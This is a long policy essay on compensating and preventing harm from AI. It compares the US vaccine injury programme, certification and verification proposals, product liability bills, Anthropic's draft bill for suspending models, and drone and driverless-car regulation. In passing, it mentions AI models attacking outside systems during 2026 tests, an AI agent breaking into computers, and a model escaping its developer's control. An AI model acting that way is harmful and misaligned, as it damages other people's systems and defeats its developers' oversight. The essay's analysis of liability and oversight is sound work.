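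Since it began, the programme has compensated half of the claimants whose cases have ended, and in the 2025 fiscal year it compensated 80 per cent. KFF suggests that a longer list of presumed injuries explains part of the rise. The mass dismissal of autism claims also lowers the earlier figures. In 2014, after most of those claims had been dismissed but before the shoulder injury was added to the list, the rate was already 66 per cent. The average award in 2025 was about $138,000.

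Most of these payments are made without a ruling on whether the vaccine caused the injury. HRSA's figures cover 11,050 compensated claims filed between 2006 and 2024. The government settled 59 per cent of them without accepting that the vaccine was to blame, and conceded another 36 per cent. Special masters or judges ruled for the claimant in only 534 contested cases, or about 28 for each year of filings. A specialist tribunal can therefore be generous to claimants while giving everyone else very little explanation of what caused the harm.

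Under a separate programme for emergency vaccines, agency staff decide claims, with no hearing, no payment for lawyers and no appeal to a court. By March 2026 they had decided 6,827 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible, or 1.4 per cent. This rate is not directly comparable with the specialist tribunal's, because the emergency programme requires stronger evidence and has no table of injuries for COVID-19 vaccines.

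### Five thousand autism claims

In the late 1990s, parents began to claim that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Autism was not on the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, so each family would have had to prove causation separately. More than 1,300 families filed in 2002 alone. That July, the special masters set up the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, which put the claims on hold while a few test cases settled whether vaccines could cause autism. A family could join by filing a short form, and could leave at any time to argue its own case. Estimates of the total range from 5,400 to more than 6,000 claims, according to *Ruling on Motions* by Vowell (2015), one of the three special masters in charge.

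The families' lawyers formed a committee to run the litigation. They admitted at the outset that they did not have enough evidence and asked for time to find it, so the first hearing did not begin until June 2007. They argued that thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, caused autism either alone or in combination with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Each special master took one of the three test cases for each theory.

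The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Autism Proceedings* counts 939 medical articles in the record of the three cases on the combined theory, compared with about ten in a typical vaccine case. The three cases also produced 50 expert reports, testimony from 28 experts and 5,000 pages of transcript.

On 12 February 2009 the special masters rejected the combined theory in all three cases. Courthouse News reported that one special master, George Hastings, found the evidence "overwhelmingly contrary" to the parents' claims and the government's experts far better qualified. The rulings against the thimerosal theory followed in March 2010, and none of those families appealed. Judges upheld all three 2009 rulings, with the Federal Circuit deciding the last appeal in August 2010. The programme then dismissed 4,342 claims of all kinds in two fiscal years, compared with 321 in the year before.

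The special masters took six years and seven months to reach the first rulings, and the last appeal ended a year and a half later. Much of that time was spent on delays the families had requested. A quicker tribunal would have ruled on less evidence, and the losing families would have had good reason to complain. Three special masters reached the same answer, which suggests consistency, although they heard the same lawyers and much of the same evidence. The government also let the test cases run to a decision, whereas Meta and Snap had settled theirs.

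Families who left the group did not necessarily get a faster answer. One couple withdrew their son's test case a month before its hearing in 2008 because they also wanted to argue other causes. Vowell was still ruling on motions in that case in September 2015, twelve and a half years after the couple first filed. She blamed much of the delay on their lawyer's missed deadlines.

Many of the parents were unconvinced by the rulings. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Vaccines court’ rejects mercury-autism link in 3 test cases* quotes J.B. Handley, a campaigner and father of a child with autism, who objected that the government had both defended the vaccines in court and paid for the science that cleared them. His objection does not make the science wrong, but people will find it harder to trust a tribunal if the department that recommends a product is also the defendant.

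### Who controls the table

Special masters apply the table, but only Congress or the health secretary can change it. The secretary has to propose a regulation, give an advisory commission at least 90 days to respond and allow 180 days for public comment. Anyone harmed by the change can then challenge it in court. The tribunal therefore decides claims under a general rule that an agency makes.

The shoulder injury shows how individual claims can inform the table. In 2010 medical staff from the programme published a study of 13 claims from people whose shoulders had hurt ever since a vaccination. The health department proposed adding the injury to the table in 2015 and added it in 2017. Later claimants no longer had to prove that the vaccination had caused the injury, as earlier ones had. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing the injury from the table, but it withdrew that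 rule after the change of president.

The department has also removed entries permanently. In 1995, after two scientific reviews, it dropped the presumption that the whooping-cough vaccine causes seizure disorders, one of the fears behind the original lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2014, it added six vaccines to the table without listing any injuries for them, so everyone hurt by one of those vaccines had to prove causation.

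Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary in 2025, has shown how much depends on who controls the vaccine injury table. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Mulls Adding Autism Symptoms to Vaccine Injury List* (2025) reported that the administration was looking for ways to let people with autism claim compensation. One idea was to widen the definitions of two brain conditions, according to KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle*.

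In January 2026 the department dismissed half the members of the commission that advises on the table, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026). In March a group allied with Kennedy petitioned him to add more than 300 injuries to the table and threatened to sue if he did not start the process of adding them, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026).

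If Kennedy added autism to the vaccine injury table, special masters would have to presume that a vaccine had caused it, which claimants failed to prove in six test cases. The government could rebut the presumption in a particular case, but the respondent would be Kennedy's own department. The change could also bankrupt the compensation fund. People can claim for injuries that occurred up to eight years before a table change, and 5,000 awards of $1 million each would cost $5 billion, more than the fund holds.

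None of this had happened by 9 October 2026, when the table still listed 14 kinds of injury, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. The long procedure gives opponents time to organise, and in March a federal judge blocked key parts of Kennedy's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. The department has meanwhile planned a table for COVID-19 vaccines in the emergency programme, where the secretary has more discretion. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reports that the department scheduled the proposal for November 2026.

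### Copying the programme for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021), Maliha, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh thought that existing liability law did too little to encourage either safety or innovation in medical AI. Their list of possible remedies included a similar special no-fault system, along with insurance and closer regulation. A no-fault system could spare a patient harmed by a diagnostic tool from having to sue a doctor, a hospital and a developer and then prove which of them made the mistake.

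Others have proposed compensation funds for robots and driverless cars. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that robot makers who paid into a fund might receive limited liability. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose that manufacturers of driverless cars finance a fund for everyone injured in crashes involving those cars, with no need to prove a defect.

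These schemes would work best where the product is easy to define. A vaccine has a fixed formula, and a nurse records when the patient received it. The programme can therefore compare claims with doses, and it has compensated about two claims for every million doses since 2006. A driverless car or a licensed tool for reading scans is fairly similar, because somebody knows which version was in use and what it was used for. A general chatbot is harder to define, because it may change every few weeks and its users ask about many subjects, from recipes to medicines such as warfarin.

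A list of presumed injuries is harder to copy for AI harm. With vaccines, researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and many reactions appear within a predictable time. A missed tumour looks the same whether software or a radiologist missed it. The patient was also already ill, so someone has to work out what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. If the law cannot presume the answer, both sides must again hire experts, as the autism families did.

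A list may not be the best response even when one is possible. Most injuries on the vaccine table are side effects that a manufacturer cannot remove from a properly made vaccine. A table for chatbots could include internal bleeding after a chatbot approves ibuprofen for someone on warfarin, and Dolan would then be paid without a dispute over fault. But anyone who knew enough to write that entry could instead require chatbots to give the right answer.

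Someone also has to pay for the awards. Suppose a scan-reading tool handles 10 million scans a year and causes one injury for every 100,000 scans, or 100 injuries a year. At the vaccine programme's average award of $138,000, compensation would total $13.8 million a year. A charge of $1.38 per scan would cover that, excluding administrative costs.

It is less obvious what to tax on a chatbot. A charge per message would be the same for a poem as for a question about drug doses. A charge on subscriptions would miss free users, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to tax. A levy on revenue would be simpler, but careful and careless companies would pay the same rate. The vaccine tax has that weakness too, but it matters less because the Food and Drug Administration has to license each vaccine before anyone can sell it. No US agency does this for chatbots. Once a fund had received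 enough claims, it could charge a higher rate to companies with more of them, as insurers do.

Congress restricted lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers because they were abandoning a product that the whole country needed. Large AI developers show no sign of leaving the market, so it is harder to justify giving them the same protection. A no-fault claim would also give injured people little reason or opportunity to obtain a company's internal documents. And a payment from a common fund would not settle who is responsible when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers.

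Some of the programme's procedures would be easier to copy than its table or its tax. An AI tribunal could pay claimants' lawyers whether they won or lost, so that people with small claims could find a lawyer. It could pause similar claims while it decided a few test cases, and publish the evidence, as the special masters did with the autism reports and transcripts. It could also let claimants leave for an ordinary court after a fixed time, although the Gardasil cases suggest that some lawyers would just wait for the deadline.

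## The case for dividing the work

The vaccine programme already divides the work between the health secretary, who writes the table, and the special masters, who apply it. Some writers want a similar division for AI because each institution can do something the others cannot. An agency can test a chatbot before release, a court can compensate Ruth Dolan, and a legislature has the mandate to decide how much risk the public should accept.

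Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, gives another reason not to leave everything to lawsuits. During a long case, companies invest on the assumption that their conduct is legal, which makes judges hesitant to rule against a whole industry. Wilf-Townsend would keep the courts but give them less to settle, through agency rules, outside auditors, faster procedure and safe harbours, which protect companies from some liability if they meet set conditions.

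### Scherer's certificate

Scherer proposed the best-known division in 2016, as an Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The legislature would set the goals that AI be safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests. A new agency staffed by AI specialists would do nearly everything else before a system reached the public. The agency would define "artificial intelligence", but the legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines the extent of the agency's power.

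A developer that wanted a certificate would give the agency its source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to certain uses, so a chatbot might be certified for general questions but not for questions about medicines. New versions of a certified system would go through a shorter review.

The agency could not ban a system that lacked a certificate. The pressure to get one would come from the courts, which would apply different liability rules to certified and uncertified systems. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused. They would also be jointly and severally liable, so the injured person could collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever paid would then have to recover the others' shares.

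Suppose that Dolan used the chatbot through a pharmacy chain's app and that her injury cost her $60,000. Suppose also that the agency certified the developer's chatbot in March, and that in May the chain removed an instruction to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. The court would first hold a hearing on whether the chatbot still matched the certified version when it answered her. If it answered her after the May change, the chain would be strictly liable because it made the change. To win against the developer, Dolan would have to prove carelessness, perhaps by showing that a competent developer would have tested common pairs of drugs. If nobody had changed the chatbot, she would have to prove carelessness against both companies and might recover none of the $60,000.

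If the chatbot had no certificate, Dolan would only have to prove that its answer caused her bleeding. She could collect all $60,000 from the chain. If the court put two thirds of the responsibility on the developer, the chain could recover $40,000 from the developer, unless it had gone bankrupt. That risk gives the chain a reason to ask about certification before it puts a chatbot in its app. Dolan would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, whether or not it was certified, because the statute would already have set the standard of liability.

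The certificate has a cost for injured people, though. Suppose an uncertified chatbot injures 200 people a year at $60,000 each, so the developer owes $12 million. Certification halves the number of injuries to 100, and a quarter of those people can prove negligence. The developer now pays

25 × $60,000 = $1.5 million,

which makes certification worth up to $10.5 million a year to it. Total harm falls from $12 million to $6 million. But 75 people now bear $4.5 million of it themselves, when previously everyone could have claimed. Scherer's agency would run a compensation fund, but only for people who had won a negligence case against companies that could not pay.

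After each successful negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those issued after air accidents. That way, courts would rely on the agency's certificates and also send information back to it.

Scherer would also exempt research from strict liability if the developer follows the agency's testing rules, which might forbid tests on networked computers. Under such a rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have lost the exemption when their models attacked outside systems during tests in 2026. But Scherer's scheme would not have let anyone stop the tests in advance. Scherer accepted that compulsory approval, like that required for medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

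### Private verification bodies

Several American states have considered a bargain like the one in Ball's 2025 framework. The private certifiers in these proposals are usually called independent verification organisations. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a version in which a company would gain some protection from liability by meeting a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety.

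California's SB 813 began as a version of this bargain. The law firm Pillsbury called the protection a "certification shield". In one version, the state attorney general would have approved the private bodies for three years at a time. If a certified system then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have mattered most when the evidence was evenly balanced or missing.

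The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that this protection was no longer in the bill when it became law in September 2026. A state agency has until January 2028 to arrange how it will select and regulate the verification bodies. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Without the protection, developers have lost most of their legal reason to use a verification body. They could still show a jury a favourable assessment, but the law does not specify how much it should count.

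Other states have been cautious too. Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for verification bodies, reports that Virginia ordered a study of the idea and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. Illinois went further by making outside audits compulsory for large developers. In July 2026 it was the only state to have done so, according to DLA Piper (2026). Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that independent verification "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". This is plausible because a private body can change its tests without a public comment period, but companies and the public then lose that chance to object.

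### Product liability by statute

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would settle the hardest legal question by defining an AI system as a product, and leave courts to decide almost everything else. The bill would create a federal claim against a system's developer for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue. A business that deployed a system would be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified the system. States could keep laws that give people more protection.

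Under the bill, Dolan would not have to argue about whether an AI system is a product or a service, but she would still need experts to explain what was wrong with the design. The bill creates no agency to certify systems or write safety standards, so a jury would have no official guidance on what competent testing involves.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, ties court decisions more closely to the work of regulators. It applies through each member state's national law and does not require an injured person to prove carelessness. A judge must presume that a product was defective if it broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A recall by a public authority also counts as evidence of a defect. A rule that an agency writes or enforces before the harm can therefore make it easier for the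 injured person to prove a defect afterwards.

The directive also deals with missing evidence. If Dolan lived in France and could show that her claim was plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose its test records, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect was likely.

Even so, the directive does not fully settle the American question about chatbots. According to its introduction, information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that incorrect health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian woman had followed a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A developer could make the same argument about a chatbot's answer on ibuprofen. Dolan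 could reply that a chatbot generates its answers, so a wrong one shows a fault in the software, much as Garcia blamed the design of an app. National courts will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover losses from a break-in by someone else's AI agent.

### Who can block a model

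Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would divide the power to stop the most advanced AI models. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, outside evaluators would assess these models every 180 days. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could not block the model itself and would have to ask a federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days.

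The court could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Injury claims would stay with the states, and the draft leaves their common law on liability in place.

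Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, with no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft therefore provides for expert opinion but leaves the decision to a generalist.

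Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard it against abuse, and he compared the procedure with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and replies that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court later, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. Cimino's worry is reasonable, but a quick appeal would address much of it. He agreed that the bar for blocking must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic has also said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws.

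Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive moved some way towards the critics. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies, a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and control of the industry's pace. Government agencies or testers they license would examine each advanced model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or even its training through a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). That wording suggests that an agency would decide first, as Mowshowitz wanted, although it does not rule out a later appeal to a court. The five principles do not cover compensation, so injured people would presumably rely on existing law.

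| Plan | Who decides before harm | Who decides after harm | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's proposal | An agency, which can certify but not ban | Courts | The certificate, and a public report after a successful negligence suit |
| California's SB 813, earlier version | A private body that the attorney general approves | Courts | A presumption of reasonable care |
| California's SB 813, as enacted | A private body, if the developer volunteers | Courts | An assessment with no fixed legal effect |
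| AI LEAD Act | Nobody new | Courts | No certificate or official standard |
| EU directive, alongside the AI Act | The European Commission and national safety authorities | National courts | Breaches of safety rules, which can establish a defect |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Mainly state courts | The evaluator's warning and the department's evidence |
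| Amodei's plan | The government, with licensed testers | Not addressed | Test results and reports of serious incidents |

### How drones got their rules

Many American institutions dealt with small drones between 2011 and 2017. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam drone around the University of Virginia to film an advertisement for its medical centre. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, fined him $10,000 in 2013. It alleged that he had flown through a tunnel with cars in it and made a man duck out of the way. The FAA had no regulation for small drones, so it relied on an old rule against operating an "aircraft" carelessly or recklessly.

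Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and hears appeals against FAA penalties. In March 2014 one of its administrative judges dismissed the case. He noted that the FAA's reading of "aircraft" would include a paper aeroplane, and that the agency had only a non-binding policy statement on drones. The FAA appealed, which suspended the ruling. That November the full board reversed it, holding that any device used for flight is an aircraft, with or without a pilot on board. The board sent the case back to the judge to decide whether Pirker had been reckless, but in January 2015 he settled for $1,100 without admitting anything.

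The board's ruling confirmed that the FAA could punish dangerous drone flights but did little to clarify how pilots could fly safely. The FAA set specific requirements through rulemaking. From August 2016, anyone flying a small drone commercially had to pass a test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet.

In 2012 Congress forbade the FAA to make new rules for model aircraft, but the agency required their owners to register from December 2015. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement for model aircraft. The judges could decide the case without knowing whether registration improved safety, because the statute plainly prohibited the requirement. Congress restored registration that December.

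The regulation of drones is fairly good evidence for dividing the work. The board decided that a drone is an aircraft, the FAA wrote technical rules, and the court struck down a registration requirement that the FAA's statute didn't allow. Congress then restored the requirement. Each could correct another's mistake without taking over the whole subject. But the board's ruling came more than three years after Pirker's flight, and detailed rules for commercial pilots took almost five. The FAA also started with a broad statute and decades of experience in aviation, while no American agency has comparable authority over AI.

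None of these decisions settled private disputes about drones, either. In 2015 William Merideth of Kentucky shot down a drone that he said was over his property. The drone's owner, David Boggs, asked a federal court for $1,500 and a declaration that he had been flying lawfully in federal airspace. In 2017 the judge dismissed the suit because the claim belonged in a state court, which left open the question of when a landowner may object to a drone overhead.

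### Delay, duplication and weak certificates

Every transfer between institutions takes time. Suppose that, under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator takes the full 72 hours to report a danger, the Commerce Department needs ten days to prepare its case and the judge takes another 14. The public could use the model for 27 days after the evaluator found the danger. If the department could block the model as soon as it received the report, the delay would be three days. If the court then took 14 days to reverse the department, the developer would lose two weeks of business, which is easier to recover from than the release of a biological weapon. Putting the agency first therefore makes sense for severe and irreversible risks, though less so for ordinary ones.

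Dividing the work can also make people argue the same point twice. In Scherer's scheme, a developer would defend its testing before the agency to get a certificate, and again in court if Dolan alleged negligence. The hearing on which version she used might become as involved as a trial, since a chatbot can change several times between certification and an injury. The developer could reduce that problem by keeping a dated record of every version, and the statute could require courts to presume against any company that didn't.

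Some repetition is useful. If the agency missed the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, Dolan's suit might be how it found out. Repetition is wasteful when a court has to rebuild evidence that the agency already holds, so a sensible statute would give both sides access to the agency's test records.

A weak certificate is a more serious danger, because it can protect a developer in court without making its system safer. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and the developer may pay them as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator a company picks may be the government's only source of information from inside that company. A rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would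 require evaluators to be licensed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, but rechecking would be harder than measuring smoke again, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe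 enough.

The legal protection can also depend on how thorough the check was. In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared because it resembled older devices. The court noted that such a review took about 20 hours on average, against 1,200 for full approval. In 2008 it held that full approval bars most state-law claims over a device's design and warnings. A legislature could make a similar distinction for AI by treating a quick private audit only as evidence of care and giving the developer a stronger defence after months of testing by a public agency.

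## How long each venue takes to produce a rule

Passing a question from one institution to another adds delay, but each institution can be slow by itself. Comparisons of their speed often mislead because they set an agency's quickest kind of decision against a court's slowest. An emergency order stops one company from doing something, sometimes before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. A first decision, such as a verdict or a recall, settles one dispute. Only a binding rule ends the lag, because it also covers people who took no part in the dispute. In the United States, driverless cars have led to all three kinds of decision, in several venues.

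### Driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) alleged that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the first stop and had not mentioned the second movement. The department learned of the second movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October, 22 days after the incident. Getting the full video had taken half of that time. *DMV Statement on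 Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the suspension had no set end date and that Cruise could demand a hearing, but that a hearing would not pause the suspension.

The department acted faster against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, though the public did not find out until 17 November. A person suing for compensation over the construction-zone incident would have had nothing to claim for, since it caused no collisions or injuries, according to what Waymo told Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

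The six-day figure makes the ban look faster than it was, however. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Counting from that date, the ban took 177 days. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and restarted them later in the year. In between, it issued a recall and told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. The recall was quick, but the cars kept driving into construction zones afterward.

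Both orders also depended on years of preparation. In 2012 the legislature told the DMV to regulate driverless cars, and the department did not allow testing without a safety driver until 2018 (California DMV, 2025). Cruise and Waymo needed permits, which the department could suspend or restrict. No American agency issues permits for chatbots, so a new AI regulator could not expect to act in 22 days unless its statute gave it a similar power from the start.

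Neither order bound any other company. To bind the others, the DMV had to change its regulations, which took much longer. It held workshops in 2023, published a draft on 30 August 2024 and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, 20 months after the draft. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists three rounds of public comment on the formal proposal. Some of that time was useful. The proposal would have accidentally stopped driverless trucks from carrying ordinary household cleaning products, and the department corrected it after companies objected. The department also dropped a requirement to report every time a test driver switched the system off, because many of those cases had nothing to do with safety.

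The new rules let the California DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speed when suspending the whole permit would go too far, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The freeway ban on Waymo looks like a use of that power. If so, the slow rulemaking made the later emergency order narrower, so Waymo could keep driving on city streets.

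The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, investigates defects and can order recalls. Its record on Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver, shows that the agency may have to revisit a quick decision. NHTSA opened an investigation after a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Two years and four months later, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, and by April 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had worked. A separate federal investigation, covering 3.2 million Teslas, was one step short of a recall in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

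A jury took even longer to decide a case about Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was severely injured.

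Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla on 22 April 2021. More than four years later, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims could go to trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In August 2025, six years and three months after the crash, the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Nearly a third of that time had passed before anyone sued, and faster court procedure could not have shortened that part.

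As the trial opened, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted that Autopilot had been linked to more than a dozen American deaths, yet Tesla had never faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated case. The first such finding came more than nine years after the fatal crash of May 2016. Tesla made the evidence harder to get by denying that it had certain crash data, which an outside researcher then recovered. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom penalised Tesla for this and called its violations "willful".

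The verdict still does not bind anyone outside the case. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Its ruling would guide federal judges, but Florida's own courts have final authority over Florida law. Tesla has continued to settle lawsuits, most recently the one reported in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

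The product had also changed by the time of the verdict. Business groups supporting Tesla attack the verdict by pointing out that Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). The jury therefore had to decide what a 2019 car should have included. The plaintiffs suggested, among other things, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla began using a cabin camera for this in 2021, four years before the verdict.

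### Copyright and workplace safety

Some copyright cases over technology that predated AI produced rules that bound the whole country. Universal Studios and Disney sued Sony in November 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers were using it to copy television programmes. A trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979, an appeals court ruled for the studios in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in January 1984, seven years and two months after the case began. The Court held that people may record a programme to watch later, and that the seller of a machine with substantial lawful uses is not liable for its customers' copying.

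*Google v. Oracle* took ten years and eight months. Oracle sued in August 2010 because Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming language into Android, its phone software. After two trials and two appeals, the Supreme Court decided in April 2021 that the copying was fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. The justices left open one of the main questions, whether copyright covers that kind of code at all, citing the rapid pace of technological change as a reason to decide no more than they had to.

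The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train language models. By May 2026 the docket listed more than 1,300 filings and orders, and Wilf-Townsend saw no sign that the trial court, let alone an appeals court, was close to resolving the case.

Agencies can be just as slow when they write safety rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, about as long as the Betamax case. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the growing number of procedural steps, changes in the agency's priorities and the courts' strict review of its evidence. The delay from court review partly results from dividing the work between agencies and courts,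 since an agency that expects a lawsuit will spend longer preparing its case.

OSHA takes longer than most agencies to issue a rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO followed 16 rules at several agencies and found that they took about four years on average. OSHA can also issue a temporary standard without the usual procedure if workers are in grave danger, but as of a 2012 GAO report, OSHA had not done so since 1983. An agency may leave an emergency power unused because the emergency is too difficult to prove.

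### When delay decides the case

Wilf-Townsend argues that judges become more reluctant to rule against an industry as it invests more. If so, delay can change the outcome of a case as well as postpone it. Most of the important legal questions about AI are close enough that a judge could write a respectable opinion either way. A ruling against the industry in 2023 would have been awkward for a few companies, but the same ruling a few years later might damage the economy.

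Wilf-Townsend calculates that the amount Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a country's annual output, between Sweden and Argentina. In the first months of the year, the docket in the New York Times case grew from entry 1,082, about some of Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, about the questioning of an expert. Over about the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion.

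Wilf-Townsend expects that judges will now find it very hard to hold that training a model on freely available web pages breaches copyright. By one count, copyright owners had filed 105 suits against AI companies, and only one ruling, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had led to major liability. The case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Judge William Alsup had ruled against the company only for collecting pirated books, not for training models.

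*Bartz* is weak evidence for the theory because Alsup explained why he held that training on books was fair use, and he may simply have believed his reasons. The older cases are mixed. Sony and Google both won after millions of people were using their products. But the appeals court in the Betamax case ruled against Sony when recorders were already selling well, and four of the nine Supreme Court justices would have done the same.

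Napster is a better counterexample. Record companies sued the music-sharing service in December 1999, and it had tens of millions of users by the time an appeals court largely upheld an order against it in February 2001. It closed that summer. Napster was popular, but it had very little revenue and the rest of the economy did not depend on it. If Wilf-Townsend is right, the money and jobs a ruling would put at risk probably matter more than popularity, and advanced AI has far more of both than Napster had. The speed of the case may also have mattered, since the judges ruled before anyone had built an industry on file-sharing.

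Delay does not always favour AI companies. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of healthcare, where a company may decide not to use a tool if it cannot tell whether it would be liable for the tool's mistakes. A hospital might leave a good system for checking drug combinations switched off for years while it waited for a court to decide somebody else's case, and its patients would probably never know they had lost out.

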